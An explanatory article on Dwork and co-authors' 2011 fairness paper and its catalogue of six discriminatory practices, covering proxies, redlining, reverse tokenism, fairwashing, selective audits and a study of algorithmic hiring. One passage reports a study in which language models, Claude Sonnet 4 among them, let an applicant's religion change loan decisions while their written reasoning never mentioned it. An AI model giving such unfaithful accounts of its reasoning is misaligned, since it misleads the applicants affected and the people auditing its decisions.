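# Dwork and co-authors' "Catalog of Evils" and the long-term effects of decisions that look fair

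## What problem were Dwork and her co-authors trying to solve?

The "Catalog of Evils" is an informal list of six discriminatory practices at the end of *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a paper by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. The paper is about decisions that classify people, such as which applicants get a loan, which students get a university place, and which advertisement a website visitor sees. Dwork and her co-authors asked how an organisation could still make such decisions to its own advantage without discriminating against a racial minority or another group protected by law, policy or ethics. They proposed a mathematical condition for fair decisions and drew up the catalogue to list the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

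Dwork and her co-authors posted the paper online in 2011. The conference version appeared in January 2012 in the proceedings of the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. Dwork and Reingold then worked at Microsoft Research, Hardt at IBM Research, and Pitassi and Zemel at the University of Toronto.

### The credit card page

The motivating case was a Wall Street Journal article of 4 August 2010, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, in which Emily Steel and Julia Angwin described how the bank Capital One chose which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The bank relied on a New York company called [x+1]. When someone opened the credit card page, [x+1] read the information passing between the visitor's computer and the site, worked out a ZIP code, and used data from the research firm Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups,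 all without the visitor typing anything. The company said it could analyse thousands of pieces of information about a visitor in a fifth of a second.

Steel and Angwin had eight people try the page. Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, was placed in a group called "White Picket Fences", whose median household income was $53,901. She saw some of the bank's least generous cards, for people with "average" credit. Thomas Burney, a building contractor elsewhere in Colorado, saw a single card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of zero. Both thought the guess about them was reasonable.

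Dwork and her co-authors worried that the same system could lead to steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Steel and Angwin that a bank can legally suggest cards, but could break the law if its suggestions led minority customers with solid credit into higher rates. Capital One replied that visitors could apply for any card they liked and that it did not use [x+1] in lending decisions. The company [x+1] said that its credit card services used no data on gender, ethnicity or age. The article did not show that steering had taken place, and the 2011 paper raises it only as a concern. The paper also lists browsing history among the data behind the 66 groups, but the newspaper reported that [x+1] used browsing databases for some clients and not for Capital One.

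In *Racism in the Credit Card Industry*, the legal scholar Andrea Freeman describes a case closer to the one Dwork and her co-authors feared. After Karyn Morton clicked once on Capital One's site, it assigned her to a segment called "City Roots" and offered her two cards. The profile correctly described her as a Black homeowner in Detroit, but it also described her as a retired woman over sixty-five with some high school education. She was thirty-three, had a law degree and earned three times the predicted salary. One visitor's case cannot establish a pattern, but it shows that a group label can be badly wrong about a person's finances even when it is right about her race.

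### Classifiers and lotteries

A classifier is a rule that takes data about a person and returns a class. The paper usually has two classes, 1 and 0, which might stand for "gets the loan" and "does not". Dwork and her co-authors call whoever wants people classified the "vendor"; "decision-maker" is a plainer term that fits banks, employers and advertisers. They write S for the protected group, the people the rule must shield from discrimination. Everyone else is in the complement of S.

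Their scheme has two steps. A "data owner" first assigns people to intermediate types, called archetypes, and the decision-maker then chooses what each archetype gets. In the credit card case, [x+1] is the data owner, the 66 groups are the archetypes, and Capital One is the decision-maker. The fairness conditions apply to the first step, and the bank may do as it likes in the second. Dwork and colleagues wanted protection that would hold whatever classifier the bank built, without anyone having to inspect it. Where a single firm does both steps, they suggest that its compliance division handle the first and its data miners the second.

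The first step is also random. For each person x, the data owner computes a set of probabilities, written M(x), and then draws from them. Leaving out the archetypes for simplicity, an applicant might get a 60% chance of a loan, and the bank would hold a lottery with those odds. Any fixed cutoff would give opposite answers to two nearly identical people, one just above the line and one just below. Probabilities can change gradually, so those two people can get similar odds.

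### Ideas of fairness, on one example

Suppose a bank has ten loans to give and twenty applicants, ten in S and ten outside it. Four of the applicants in S and six of the others would repay.

"Fairness through blindness" means ignoring the protected attribute. The bank removes group membership from the file and decides using what remains, such as income, postcode and repayment history. It could then give all ten loans to people outside S and still be blind, since blindness restricts only what the bank looks at. Dwork and her co-authors reject this approach because the remaining entries can reveal group membership.

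Statistical parity, which later writers also call demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. Here that means five loans to S and five to the rest. Half the applicants and half the borrowers are then in S, so knowing that someone got a loan doesn't help you guess their group. Formally, a randomly chosen member of S must have the same probability of each outcome as a randomly chosen applicant outside S, up to a small permitted error. Dwork and her co-authors regard parity as generally desirable and build it into their own method as a second condition, but they do not think it is enough, because the bank can still choose which members of S get the five loans.

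Hardt returned to the subject in 2016 with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their criterion, equal opportunity, compares selection rates only among people who would succeed if selected. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in *Introduction to Fairness*, a lecture for a course at Toronto, list it among the definitions that depend on actual as well as predicted outcomes. If the bank could identify all ten good borrowers, it would make four loans in S and six outside. Equal opportunity would hold because every good borrower would get a loan, but statistical parity would fail because the overall selection rates would be 40% and 60%. If the bank instead made five loans in each group, choosing as well as it could, all four good borrowers in S would get loans but only five of the six outside S would, so parity would hold and equal opportunity would fail. To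 check equal opportunity, the bank must know who would have repaid, which it does not observe for the people it turns away.

The 2011 paper's own proposal, individual fairness, compares pairs of people. Applicants who are similar for the purpose of the loan should have similar chances of getting it, whichever groups they belong to. Dwork and her co-authors observe that real complaints often take this form. They cite a lawsuit that a woman started against Wal-Mart because a man with the same job title and less experience earned $10,000 a year more than she did. Her complaint could be understood without knowing the average pay of men and women.

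### The Lipschitz condition

To turn "similar people, similar chances" into something a computer can check, the authors need two measures of distance. The similarity metric d(x, y) is a number for how different two people are with respect to one particular task. The other measure, D, is a number for how different two sets of probabilities are. Individual fairness then requires, for every pair of people x and y,

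D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Two people's chances must not differ by more than the people themselves do. Mathematicians call this bound a Lipschitz condition.

One choice for D is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two probabilities of each outcome and halves the sum. With only two outcomes, loan or no loan, it is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. Suppose the metric sets the distance between one applicant from S and one from outside it at 0.1. If the first has a 60% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 50% and 70%. The bank may not promise a loan to one and refuse the other. At distance 0 the two chances must be equal, and at distance 1 the condition places no limit on them.

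The condition does not determine how high applicants' chances of getting a loan should be. Chances of 5% and 12% would satisfy it just as well as 60% and 67%, because the metric only compares applicants with each other and does not measure what anyone deserves. The condition also allows two applicants with identical chances to enter the draw and only one to get a loan.

The condition would be close to useless without the lottery. If the bank gave every applicant a definite yes or no, the gap between two people's chances would always be 0 or 1, so any two applicants less than 1 apart would have to get the same answer. In a row of applicants, each 0.1 from the next, the bank would then have to give the strongest and the weakest the same answer.

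Total variation allows large relative differences when probabilities are small. At a distance of 0.1, one applicant can have a 1% chance and the other an 11% chance. Dwork and her co-authors also use a stricter measure, based on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. Under that measure, a distance of 0.1 allows a factor of at most about 1.1, so if one applicant has a 1% chance, the other can have at most about a 1.1% chance. They add that the distances between applicants would typically have to be larger with this measure, or the condition may be too strict.

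Using archetypes preserves the guarantee. If the data owner's random assignment meets the condition, the final chances of any two people also differ by at most d(x, y), whatever the bank decides to do with each archetype. The scheme can therefore leave that decision to the bank.

### Who says which people are similar

The approach depends on the metric, which Dwork and her co-authors want someone outside both the bank and the data owner to impose. They think it should be public and open to debate and revision. In a talk at Princeton in September 2011, also titled *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork said that organisations already apply similarity metrics in many settings but often keep them hidden, and she presented exposing the metric as part of the work's purpose. The paper's examples of metrics already in use include credit scores and the mixtures of grades and test scores used in college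 admissions.

The same line in a file can mean different things in different communities, so whoever builds the metric may have to know which group a person belongs to before judging who is comparable with whom. This is the "awareness" in the paper's title. Dwork and her co-authors expect machine learning to help with comparisons within a group, but think comparisons across groups may need human insight. They also consider asking a panel of experts to judge pairs of people and, because experts are expensive, ask how few judgements would be enough. They concede that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. That seems right, and perhaps too mild, because a metric that places the members of S far from everyone else would let a bank treat them very differently and still meet the fairness condition.

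Dwork and her co-authors call their notion of fairness "local" because it compares two people within one decision, and each new task needs its own metric and its own probabilities. A series of fair decisions therefore need not produce a just society. Two loan applicants may be far apart under a lending metric because one went to a poor school or because earlier lenders turned her away, and a bank that treats them differently for that reason can satisfy the fairness condition every time. Dwork and her co-authors also show that the condition alone guarantees statistical parity between two groups only when the groups are already close to each other under the metric.

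### A starting point for the field

Dwork and her co-authors wrote that they knew of no other work on fairness in classification and described their own as the start of its formal study. That claim is too strong if it covers statistics. In their 2018 survey of fairness definitions, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out that specialists in educational testing have studied whether tests are fair since the 1960s, judging them by how well they predict later performance at school or work.

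Dwork and her co-authors framed the question in a new way. They treated fairness as a constraint on an algorithm, which a computer can enforce while otherwise serving the decision-maker's interests as well as possible. They took the form of the constraint from differential privacy, a field Dwork had helped to found. Differential privacy requires that an analysis give nearly the same distribution of results on two databases that differ only slightly. Individual fairness requires that an algorithm give nearly the same distribution of outcomes to two people who differ only slightly according to a task-specific metric. Because of this similarity, researchers who knew differential privacy could use its tools to study fairness.

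In 2019 Pitassi and Zemel told their students of an "explosion" of fairness research over the previous five years. They attributed it to the spread of machine learning and growing attention to demographic criteria, so the 2011 paper can hardly account for all of it. Much of the paper's influence came from the terms it supplied. Their lecture introduces the subject through the failure of blindness and the split between individual and group fairness, as the paper did. The paper also left an obvious gap for later work, because it assumed that the algorithm knows the whole metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, from 2018, keeps the framework but drops that assumption, and allows the algorithm only a limited number of queries about how similar two people are.

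## What are the six evils in the catalogue?

The catalogue is Appendix A of the 2011 paper. Dwork and colleagues present it as a brief summary of "behaviors against which we wish to protect". The entries are short paragraphs in plain English, with no formulas and no test a regulator could use to decide whether a bank had done the thing described.

The list in the paper's introduction leaves out blatant discrimination and adds reverse redlining, which usually means targeting a neighbourhood with worse offers instead of withholding offers from it. The introduction refers readers to the appendix for a description of reverse redlining, but the appendix doesn't include one.

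*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), a later computer science paper on detecting discrimination in data, sorted the six evils into two categories from American law. Disparate treatment means deciding explicitly by membership in a protected class. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups even though the decision-maker used other attributes, and a claim of disparate impact starts from the outcome rather than from how the decision was made. The paper classed blatant discrimination and reverse tokenism as disparate treatment and the other four as disparate impact.

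### Blatant discrimination and discrimination by proxy

The first evil is blatant explicit discrimination, in which the decision-maker checks whether someone belongs to the protected group S and gives members a worse outcome than everyone else. For example, a bank might ask for an applicant's race and charge members of S a higher interest rate. Anyone who could read the bank's rule would see the discrimination, though an applicant who saw only her own offer might not. Someone must have chosen to include group membership in the rule, but they need not be hostile to the group. A lender who charged members of S more because he sincerely believed they repay less often would also be discriminating in this way.

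In discrimination based on redundant encoding, the decision-maker replaces the explicit check with one that is almost equivalent in practice. The bank might never ask about race but still use a combination of postcode, surname and shopping history that picks out nearly the same people. The rule looks neutral because a lender could have an innocent reason to want each of these facts. The discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. Dwork and colleagues point out that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised them.

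The third evil is redlining, a well-known form of redundant encoding in which an address stands in for group membership. The appendix uses the historian D. Bradford Hunt's definition, "arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods", generally because their residents are poor or are people of color. The pattern is visible on a map of a bank's loans, but a single refusal can pass for a judgement about the area. Because Hunt's definition includes a motive, redlining in this sense is usually deliberate.

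In the fourth entry, the decision-maker stops doing business with a segment of the population in which S is over-represented. Dwork and colleagues call this a generalisation of redlining. Members of S need not be a majority of that segment, as long as their share of it is larger than their share of the whole population. Dwork and colleagues mention no motive here, and to an outsider the policy may look like an ordinary choice of market.

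Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 100 of them in S. A bank that refuses to serve a neighbourhood of 100 people, 80 of them in S, turns away 80% of S and about 2% of everyone else. Another bank stops lending to the 200 people who shop at a certain discount chain, 40 of them in S, and so turns away 40% of S and about 18% of everyone else. Only a fifth of the chain's customers belong to S, but that is twice the group's share of the town, so the policy fits the definition.

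The three proxy entries therefore overlap but do not form a simple hierarchy. Redlining is redundant encoding by address. Cutting off a segment extends redlining from addresses to any shared characteristic, with a much looser link to S. Shopping at the discount chain is hardly "essentially equivalent" to belonging to S, so this fourth entry goes beyond redundant encoding as the appendix defines it. It also covers many ordinary business decisions, because almost any way of choosing customers excludes some groups more often than others. The appendix does not specify how large the excess must be or whether a good business reason would excuse it.

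### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The fifth evil is choosing the wrong members of S to accept. In the malicious version, the bank deliberately lends to members of S who are likely to default, at its own expense, so that the group acquires a bad record. In the careless version, it lends to members of S at random instead of looking for qualified ones, and gives the group a bad record without meaning to. In both cases, someone who only counted the loans might conclude that the bank served S well.

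The other five entries describe something wrong with a decision when the bank makes it. In this one, much of the damage comes later, when the bank or someone else consults the record. The appendix does not say how the record changes later decisions.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* gives the example of a firm that interviews two groups at equal rates but hires them at different rates, which a check on hiring would reveal. The appendix covers more than this. For instance, a bank that lends to both groups at equal rates but chooses badly among the members of S would pass a check on its lending rates.

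### Reverse tokenism

Ordinary tokenism means accepting one member of S to look fair. Dwork and colleagues thought of the reverse while imagining what could convincingly refute the complaint "The bank denied me a loan because I am a member of S." The bank might point to an obviously better-qualified applicant outside S whom it also refused. This sounds persuasive, because membership in S can't explain that refusal. But a bank that expected complaints could deliberately refuse one very good customer outside S and use that refusal to answer every complainant in S. Dwork and colleagues call this customer a "token rejectee". They offer the idea as a thought experiment and name no bank that has tried it.

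An example shows what is wrong with the bank's answer. Ten people, four of them in S, apply for five loans. Under a discriminatory rule, the bank refuses everyone in S and the strongest applicant outside S. Under a neutral rule, it refuses anyone who changed jobs in the past year.

| Applicant | Credit score | Group | Changed jobs | Discriminatory rule | Neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 | outside S | yes | refusal | refusal |
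| 2 | 760 | S | yes | refusal | refusal |
| 3 | 740 | outside S | no | loan | loan |
| 4 | 720 | outside S | no | loan | loan |
| 5 | 710 | S | no | refusal | loan |
| 6 | 690 | outside S | yes | loan | refusal |
| 7 | 680 | S | no | refusal | loan |
| 8 | 660 | outside S | no | loan | loan |
| 9 | 650 | S | yes | refusal | refusal |
| 10 | 640 | outside S | yes | loan | refusal |

Applicant 2 complains about being refused a loan, and the bank points out that applicant 1 had a better score and was also refused. Both rules refuse these two people, so the bank could give this answer whether or not it discriminates. Applicant 2 might reply that applicant 8 got a loan with a much lower score, but that is also true under both rules. Only the full table shows the difference. The discriminatory bank lent to five of the six applicants outside S and to none of the four in S, while the neutral bank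 lent to half of each group.

An honest bank can produce a token rejectee by chance. Suppose the bank uses the lottery that Dwork and colleagues propose, and six strong applicants outside S each have an independent 90% chance of a loan. The bank would refuse at least one of them nearly half the time.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* objects that reverse tokenism would not effectively hide discrimination under American law, because a single rejection barely changes the selection rates. A common guideline treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the other group's. If the discriminatory bank lent to one of the four applicants in S (25%), it could lend to only one of the six outsiders and stay within the guideline, so it would have to turn away five customers instead of one. Refusing them explicitly because they were outside S would also be disparate treatment.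 The paper compares this with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about an employer that discarded the results of a promotion test because of their disparate impact.

The objection is sound when someone has the figures for all the applicants, but the complainant in the appendix knows only about her own refusal and whichever case the bank decides to show her.

Dwork and colleagues end the entry by saying that explaining decisions seems quite difficult in general, and that redundant encodings make it harder. They don't elaborate, but the table suggests why. To explain one refusal, the bank has to describe a rule that also applies to people the complainant never hears about. Even a truthful account of the neutral rule would leave room for doubt, because in another town job changes might be so much more common in S that they served as a proxy for membership in S.

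### Comparators in discrimination cases

Complainants in American courts make the same kind of argument. A worker who sues an employer for discrimination often points to a colleague of another race or sex who was in the same position and fared better. Lawyers call this colleague a comparator. A token rejectee is in effect a comparator for the defence. Sullivan explains in *Phoenix from the Ash* that a jury may, but need not, infer discrimination from a sufficiently similar comparator, and that a less similar one may still help alongside other evidence.

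Courts disagree about how similar the two people must be. Mantell (2020), in *All Relevant Respects*, says courts often require a match in "all relevant respects" and argues that the Supreme Court rejected such a standard in *Miller-El v. Dretke* in 2005 because it would make anti-discrimination law unworkable. Edmonds (2021), in *Mopping up the Mess*, points out that the same complaint could pass the first stage in one federal circuit and fail in another. Bloomberg Law's *Judging Job Bias by Comparing Workers* describes a case in which a woman compared herself with two white male police officers. They had also failed to meet the department's fitness requirements, but the department had treated them less harshly. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the comparison because the men had failed a different test for different reasons.

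Goldberg (2011) argues in *Discrimination by Comparison* that courts depend too heavily on comparators (similar people who were treated better than the plaintiff), who often cannot be found even in ordinary cases, particularly in a mobile economy based on knowledge work. Judge Jack B. Weinstein relied on this article in a later race discrimination case. The Yale Law Journal reported that the plaintiff's comparators were factually dissimilar from her, and that Weinstein emphasised how hard it is for someone in senior management to prove discrimination in this way.

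The disputes, like the similarity metric in the 2011 paper, are about how similar two people are for a particular purpose. A judge who asks whether two officers are "similarly situated" is estimating this without a published scale. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), a study of methods for detecting discrimination, shows that someone must still choose the comparison when software is used. The usual approach compares the complainant with someone who differs only in the protected attribute. The study's alternative also adjusts whatever else would have been different about the complainant if she had belonged to the other group, which takes more imagination and modelling.

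Even a good comparison rarely settles a case on its own. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a woman whom a small firm turns down for a sales job. The firm is unlikely to admit to discrimination. The most useful evidence is a stated reason that plainly conflicts with the firm's other decisions, which she can find only if she knows what those decisions were.

### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

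Since 2019, computer scientists have studied what happens when a company explains an automated decision and has a reason to mislead. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a company to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but says it is because of their white shoes. They prove that a single explanation cannot rule out discrimination, because the company can decide with a discriminatory model and then describe another model that ignores protected attributes and gives the same answer for this person. Such models are easy to find because, when there are two possible outcomes, exactly half of all models that ignore those attributes will agree with any given decision.

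The lie can be detected when two people are alike in every legitimate respect but get different answers. If someone else is let in wearing white shoes, the shoes were not the reason for refusing the first person. To see how rare such pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the employment, sex, age and foreigner entries with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and left the rest of the record unchanged. The predicted credit risk changed in 4.25% of cases on average, and in 0.27% when they swapped only the entry for sex.

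From these rates they calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs to be confident of catching a model that used all four attributes, and 2,555 pairs to catch one that used only sex. They describe this as 99% confidence, but the numbers correspond to 99.9%. For 99%, about 106 and 1,700 pairs would be enough, respectively. A rejected applicant who has only her own case cannot run the test.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) measured how well a misleading explanation could work. The title means promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They used two public data sets, one to predict who earns more than $50,000 among 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the other to predict who will reoffend within two years among 6,167 people with criminal records in Florida. On part of each data set they trained a complex model whose predictions favoured one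 group. They set aside another part as a "suing group", people who might jointly demand an explanation. They then looked for a short list of if-then rules that matched most of the model's decisions about this group but showed a much smaller gap between men and women, or between races.

In the census data, the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women in the suing group differed by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of its decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points. In the Florida data, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but agreement was only 74.8%. A tool that ranks attributes by their influence on a model placed sex second for the census model but last for the rule list that was supposed to explain that model.

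Explaining decisions to people one at a time was easier. The authors looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income class. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and showed no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her. A company could do this without losing a good customer, whereas the bank loses one when it turns away its token rejectee.

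The group result is weaker than the individual one. In the Florida data, the explanation contradicted about a quarter of the model's decisions, and a suing group whose members compared their cases could discover that. The explanations also tended to fit slightly less well for people outside the group, so new complainants might have exposed them. But in a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading explanations can carry over to new cases and even to other models, and concluded that detecting them would be difficult in practice.

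*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) extends the argument to every explanation method that can only feed cases to a model and observe the answers. No such method can certify that a model decides fairly, because a company could build a model that treats the test cases fairly and real applicants unfairly. Better software would not remove this limit. But the argument assumes the company can tell test cases from real ones, and it does not cover an auditor who can inspect the model's inner workings.

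An explanation can also mislead without anyone intending it to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models from 2025 hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one detail of a file at a time and compared each decision with the model's written reasoning. In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the written reasoning never cited religion. Instead, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

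The unstated effects of sex and race in this study were generally a few percentage points, and all of them favoured women and minorities. The authors use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, without judging whether it is unfair. For someone reading the explanations, the direction of these effects matters less than the fact that they were left out. A complainant who read the reasoning about debt and income would have found nothing to object to.

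### Audits on chosen samples

An auditor who looks at many decisions has better evidence than a single complainant, unless the company under audit chooses which decisions the auditor sees. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using seven data sets. In each, a model selected one group at less than 80% of the rate for the other. In their scenario, the company hands over a sample that looks fairer than the full data, and a supervisor with access to all the data runs statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. Lafargue and colleagues asked how fair the sample could look without failing any of the tests.

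The company could reach the 80% guideline undetected in three of the seven cases when the sample was a tenth of the data. In the most extreme case, based on artificial bank fraud data, the true ratio between the two selection rates was 0.35, but the rates in the sample were equal. With census income data, the company could raise the ratio only from 0.30 to 0.54. Doubling the sample size reduced the best undetected ratios to 0.80 for the fraud data and 0.42 for the census data. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to demand large samples, combine several tests, and avoid letting the company choose freely which cases the auditors see.

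## Why does ignoring race or sex not stop discrimination by race or sex?

A bank that deletes race and sex from its files still has hundreds of other facts that differ between the groups, and a computer model can combine them to make a good guess about which group someone belongs to. Dwork and colleagues call this a successful attack on fairness through blindness. They argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" entries from someone's Facebook data hides little, because months or years of online activity can leave group membership "embedded holographically in the history". Just as each fragment of a hologram contains a faint image of the whole scene, each piece of a browsing history may contain a faint trace of the person's sex or race.

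### How weak clues add up

Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to S. The bank has a long list of yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they shop at a certain chain or own a certain kind of phone. Each fact is true of 60% of the people in S and 40% of everyone else, and within each group the facts are independent of one another. Someone who guesses an applicant's group from a single fact will be right 60% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin.

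To use several facts, the guesser starts with even odds of membership in S, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each true fact, and divides them by 1.5 for each false one. In this example, this means guessing S whenever more than half of the facts are true.

| Number of facts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A model will learn to guess an applicant's group from other facts if the guess helps with its task. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to approve 80% of applicants outside S and 40% of those in S, based only on group. The bank now deletes the group column and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the 101 remaining facts. Those facts are useful only for working out who is in S, so the model learns to count how many are true. It predicts an approval rate of about 40% for a typical member of S, who has 61 true facts, and about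 80% for a typical outsider, who has 40. If the bank then lends to everyone whose predicted rate is above 60%, it will discriminate far more than the officers did, approving about 98% of outsiders and 2% of S.

Deleting suspicious facts reduces the accuracy of the guess only slowly. The bank would have to delete 90 of the 101 to bring it down to 75%. Real clues overlap, since people who share a postcode often use the same shops, so a real model would need more of them to reach the same accuracy. But some, such as surnames, can be much stronger than 60 to 40.

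Such training data often comes from biased past decisions. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a British medical school that in the 1980s trained a program on its old admissions files. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

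Dwork and colleagues cite *Gaydar*, a 2009 article by Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree about Facebook friendships, as evidence that a deleted trait can be recovered. Jernigan and Mistree used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to find a threshold for predicting whether he was interested in men. Even if he left his own preference off his profile, others could predict it from his friends' profiles, which he could not edit.

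Dwork and colleagues describe the study as "somewhat informal". Any threshold based on how many of a man's friends are gay will misclassify some gay men with mostly straight friends and some straight men with many gay friends. The method also depends on friends being open about their own sexual preferences. The result is about prediction, and is not evidence that an advertiser or employer had used the method against anyone.

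Job applications also contain such clues. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of discrimination based on names, such as Jamal, and on activities associated with one sex, such as softball. Dialect can be a clue too, and it is harder for an applicant to change than a name is to remove. On this, the paper cites a 2024 *Nature* article by Valentin Hofmann and co-authors, whose title refers to "covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" by AI.

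### Redlining on maps and on web pages

In the 1930s a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Its appraisers counted the presence of Black residents against an area. American cities were so segregated that an address alone could predict a person's race as well as many weaker clues combined.

Redlining makes it easier to target the same neighbourhoods with worse loans, a practice called reverse redlining, because people whom ordinary banks turn away have fewer offers to compare. A count of a lender's loans by neighbourhood would reveal redlining, but it could make reverse redlining look like generous service unless someone also checked the interest rates and fees.

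A company can estimate a website visitor's location before she types anything, as [x+1] did for Capital One. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, calls the deliberate use of postal codes to exclude an ethnic group "a type of algorithmic red-lining". The steering that Dwork and colleagues feared is closer to reverse redlining, because the visitor gets an offer, but a worse one than she could have had.

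She is unlikely to find out, because she sees only her own page. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an experiment in which Datta and co-authors created simulated internet users who declared themselves male or female. Google showed the "men" advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries more often than it showed them to the "women". The researchers could see the difference because they controlled both sets of users, but could not establish its cause. Because the users had declared their sex, the experiment is evidence of unequal advertising, not of inference from proxies.

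### One vendor and 156 employers

The fourth evil, cutting off a segment of the population in which S is over-represented, can happen even when a decision doesn't use addresses or names. Bommasani and colleagues studied the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions.

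Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games from how random people in its database played them. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers typically rejected the others.

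The games contained no overt information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Overall, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 80% guideline. But the American guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues explain why with an extreme case in which a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet recommends men and women at equal rates overall.

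They therefore examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Number of those applications |
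|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% | 39,986 |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% | 115,317 |

If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the most selected group's rate in these positions, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

The 25.87% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact. It is not a rejection rate, since pymetrics recommended many of those applications. It covers only people who stated their race, about 40% of all applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few people stated their race.

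Because the employers used the same vendor, their decisions were also linked. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies.

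However, even the least successful applicant would have got 52 recommendations when Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. These results on repeated rejection concern individuals of every race, so they do not show that the vendor shut one racial group out of the labour market.

The screening fits the appendix's loose definition of the fourth evil even in the overall figures, because Black applicants had the lowest selection rate of the four main groups. It is much less clear whether the games worked as a proxy for race. The models may have learned a style of play that was common among a client's mostly White employees but had little to do with the job, or they may have measured something useful that happened to differ between the groups of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent measure of how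 good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance. They also could not determine whether another model would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap.

### Proxy or predictor?

Many facts that reveal group membership are also useful for the decision. Dwork and colleagues mention life insurers that were testing whether online data could identify healthy customers. Food purchases and exercise habits correlate with certain diseases, but they may also differ between ethnic groups. Banning every feature that correlates with group membership would leave an insurer or a bank with very little to use.

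Banning a good predictor can also harm the group the ban is meant to protect. Suppose 100 people in S and 100 outsiders apply to a bank that lends only where it expects at least 85% to repay. In both groups, people with a clean payment record repay 95% of the time and the others 65%. Fifty people in S have clean records, compared with 80 outsiders, so the bank makes 50 loans in S and 80 outside. A regulator then bans the payment record because it correlates with group membership, but the bank can still tell the groups apart by postcode. It expects 80% of S and 89% of the outsiders to repay, so it lends to all 100 outsiders and nobody in S.

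The payment record differs from the 101 facts in the earlier example because it predicts the outcome within each group. Among members of S, for example, those with clean records are more likely to repay. The 101 facts predicted the loan officers' decisions only because they revealed who was in S, so among members of S they predicted nothing. Checking whether a feature predicts the outcome within each group is therefore a reasonable first test of whether it is a proxy, though many real features will be partly proxy and partly predictor.

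The test fails if the outcome is a poor measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People from immigrant families may on average be poorer, live further from work and face more traffic jams. Distance from the office would predict lateness within every group and so pass the test, but the company would still turn away people who might outperform their colleagues in everything except punctuality.

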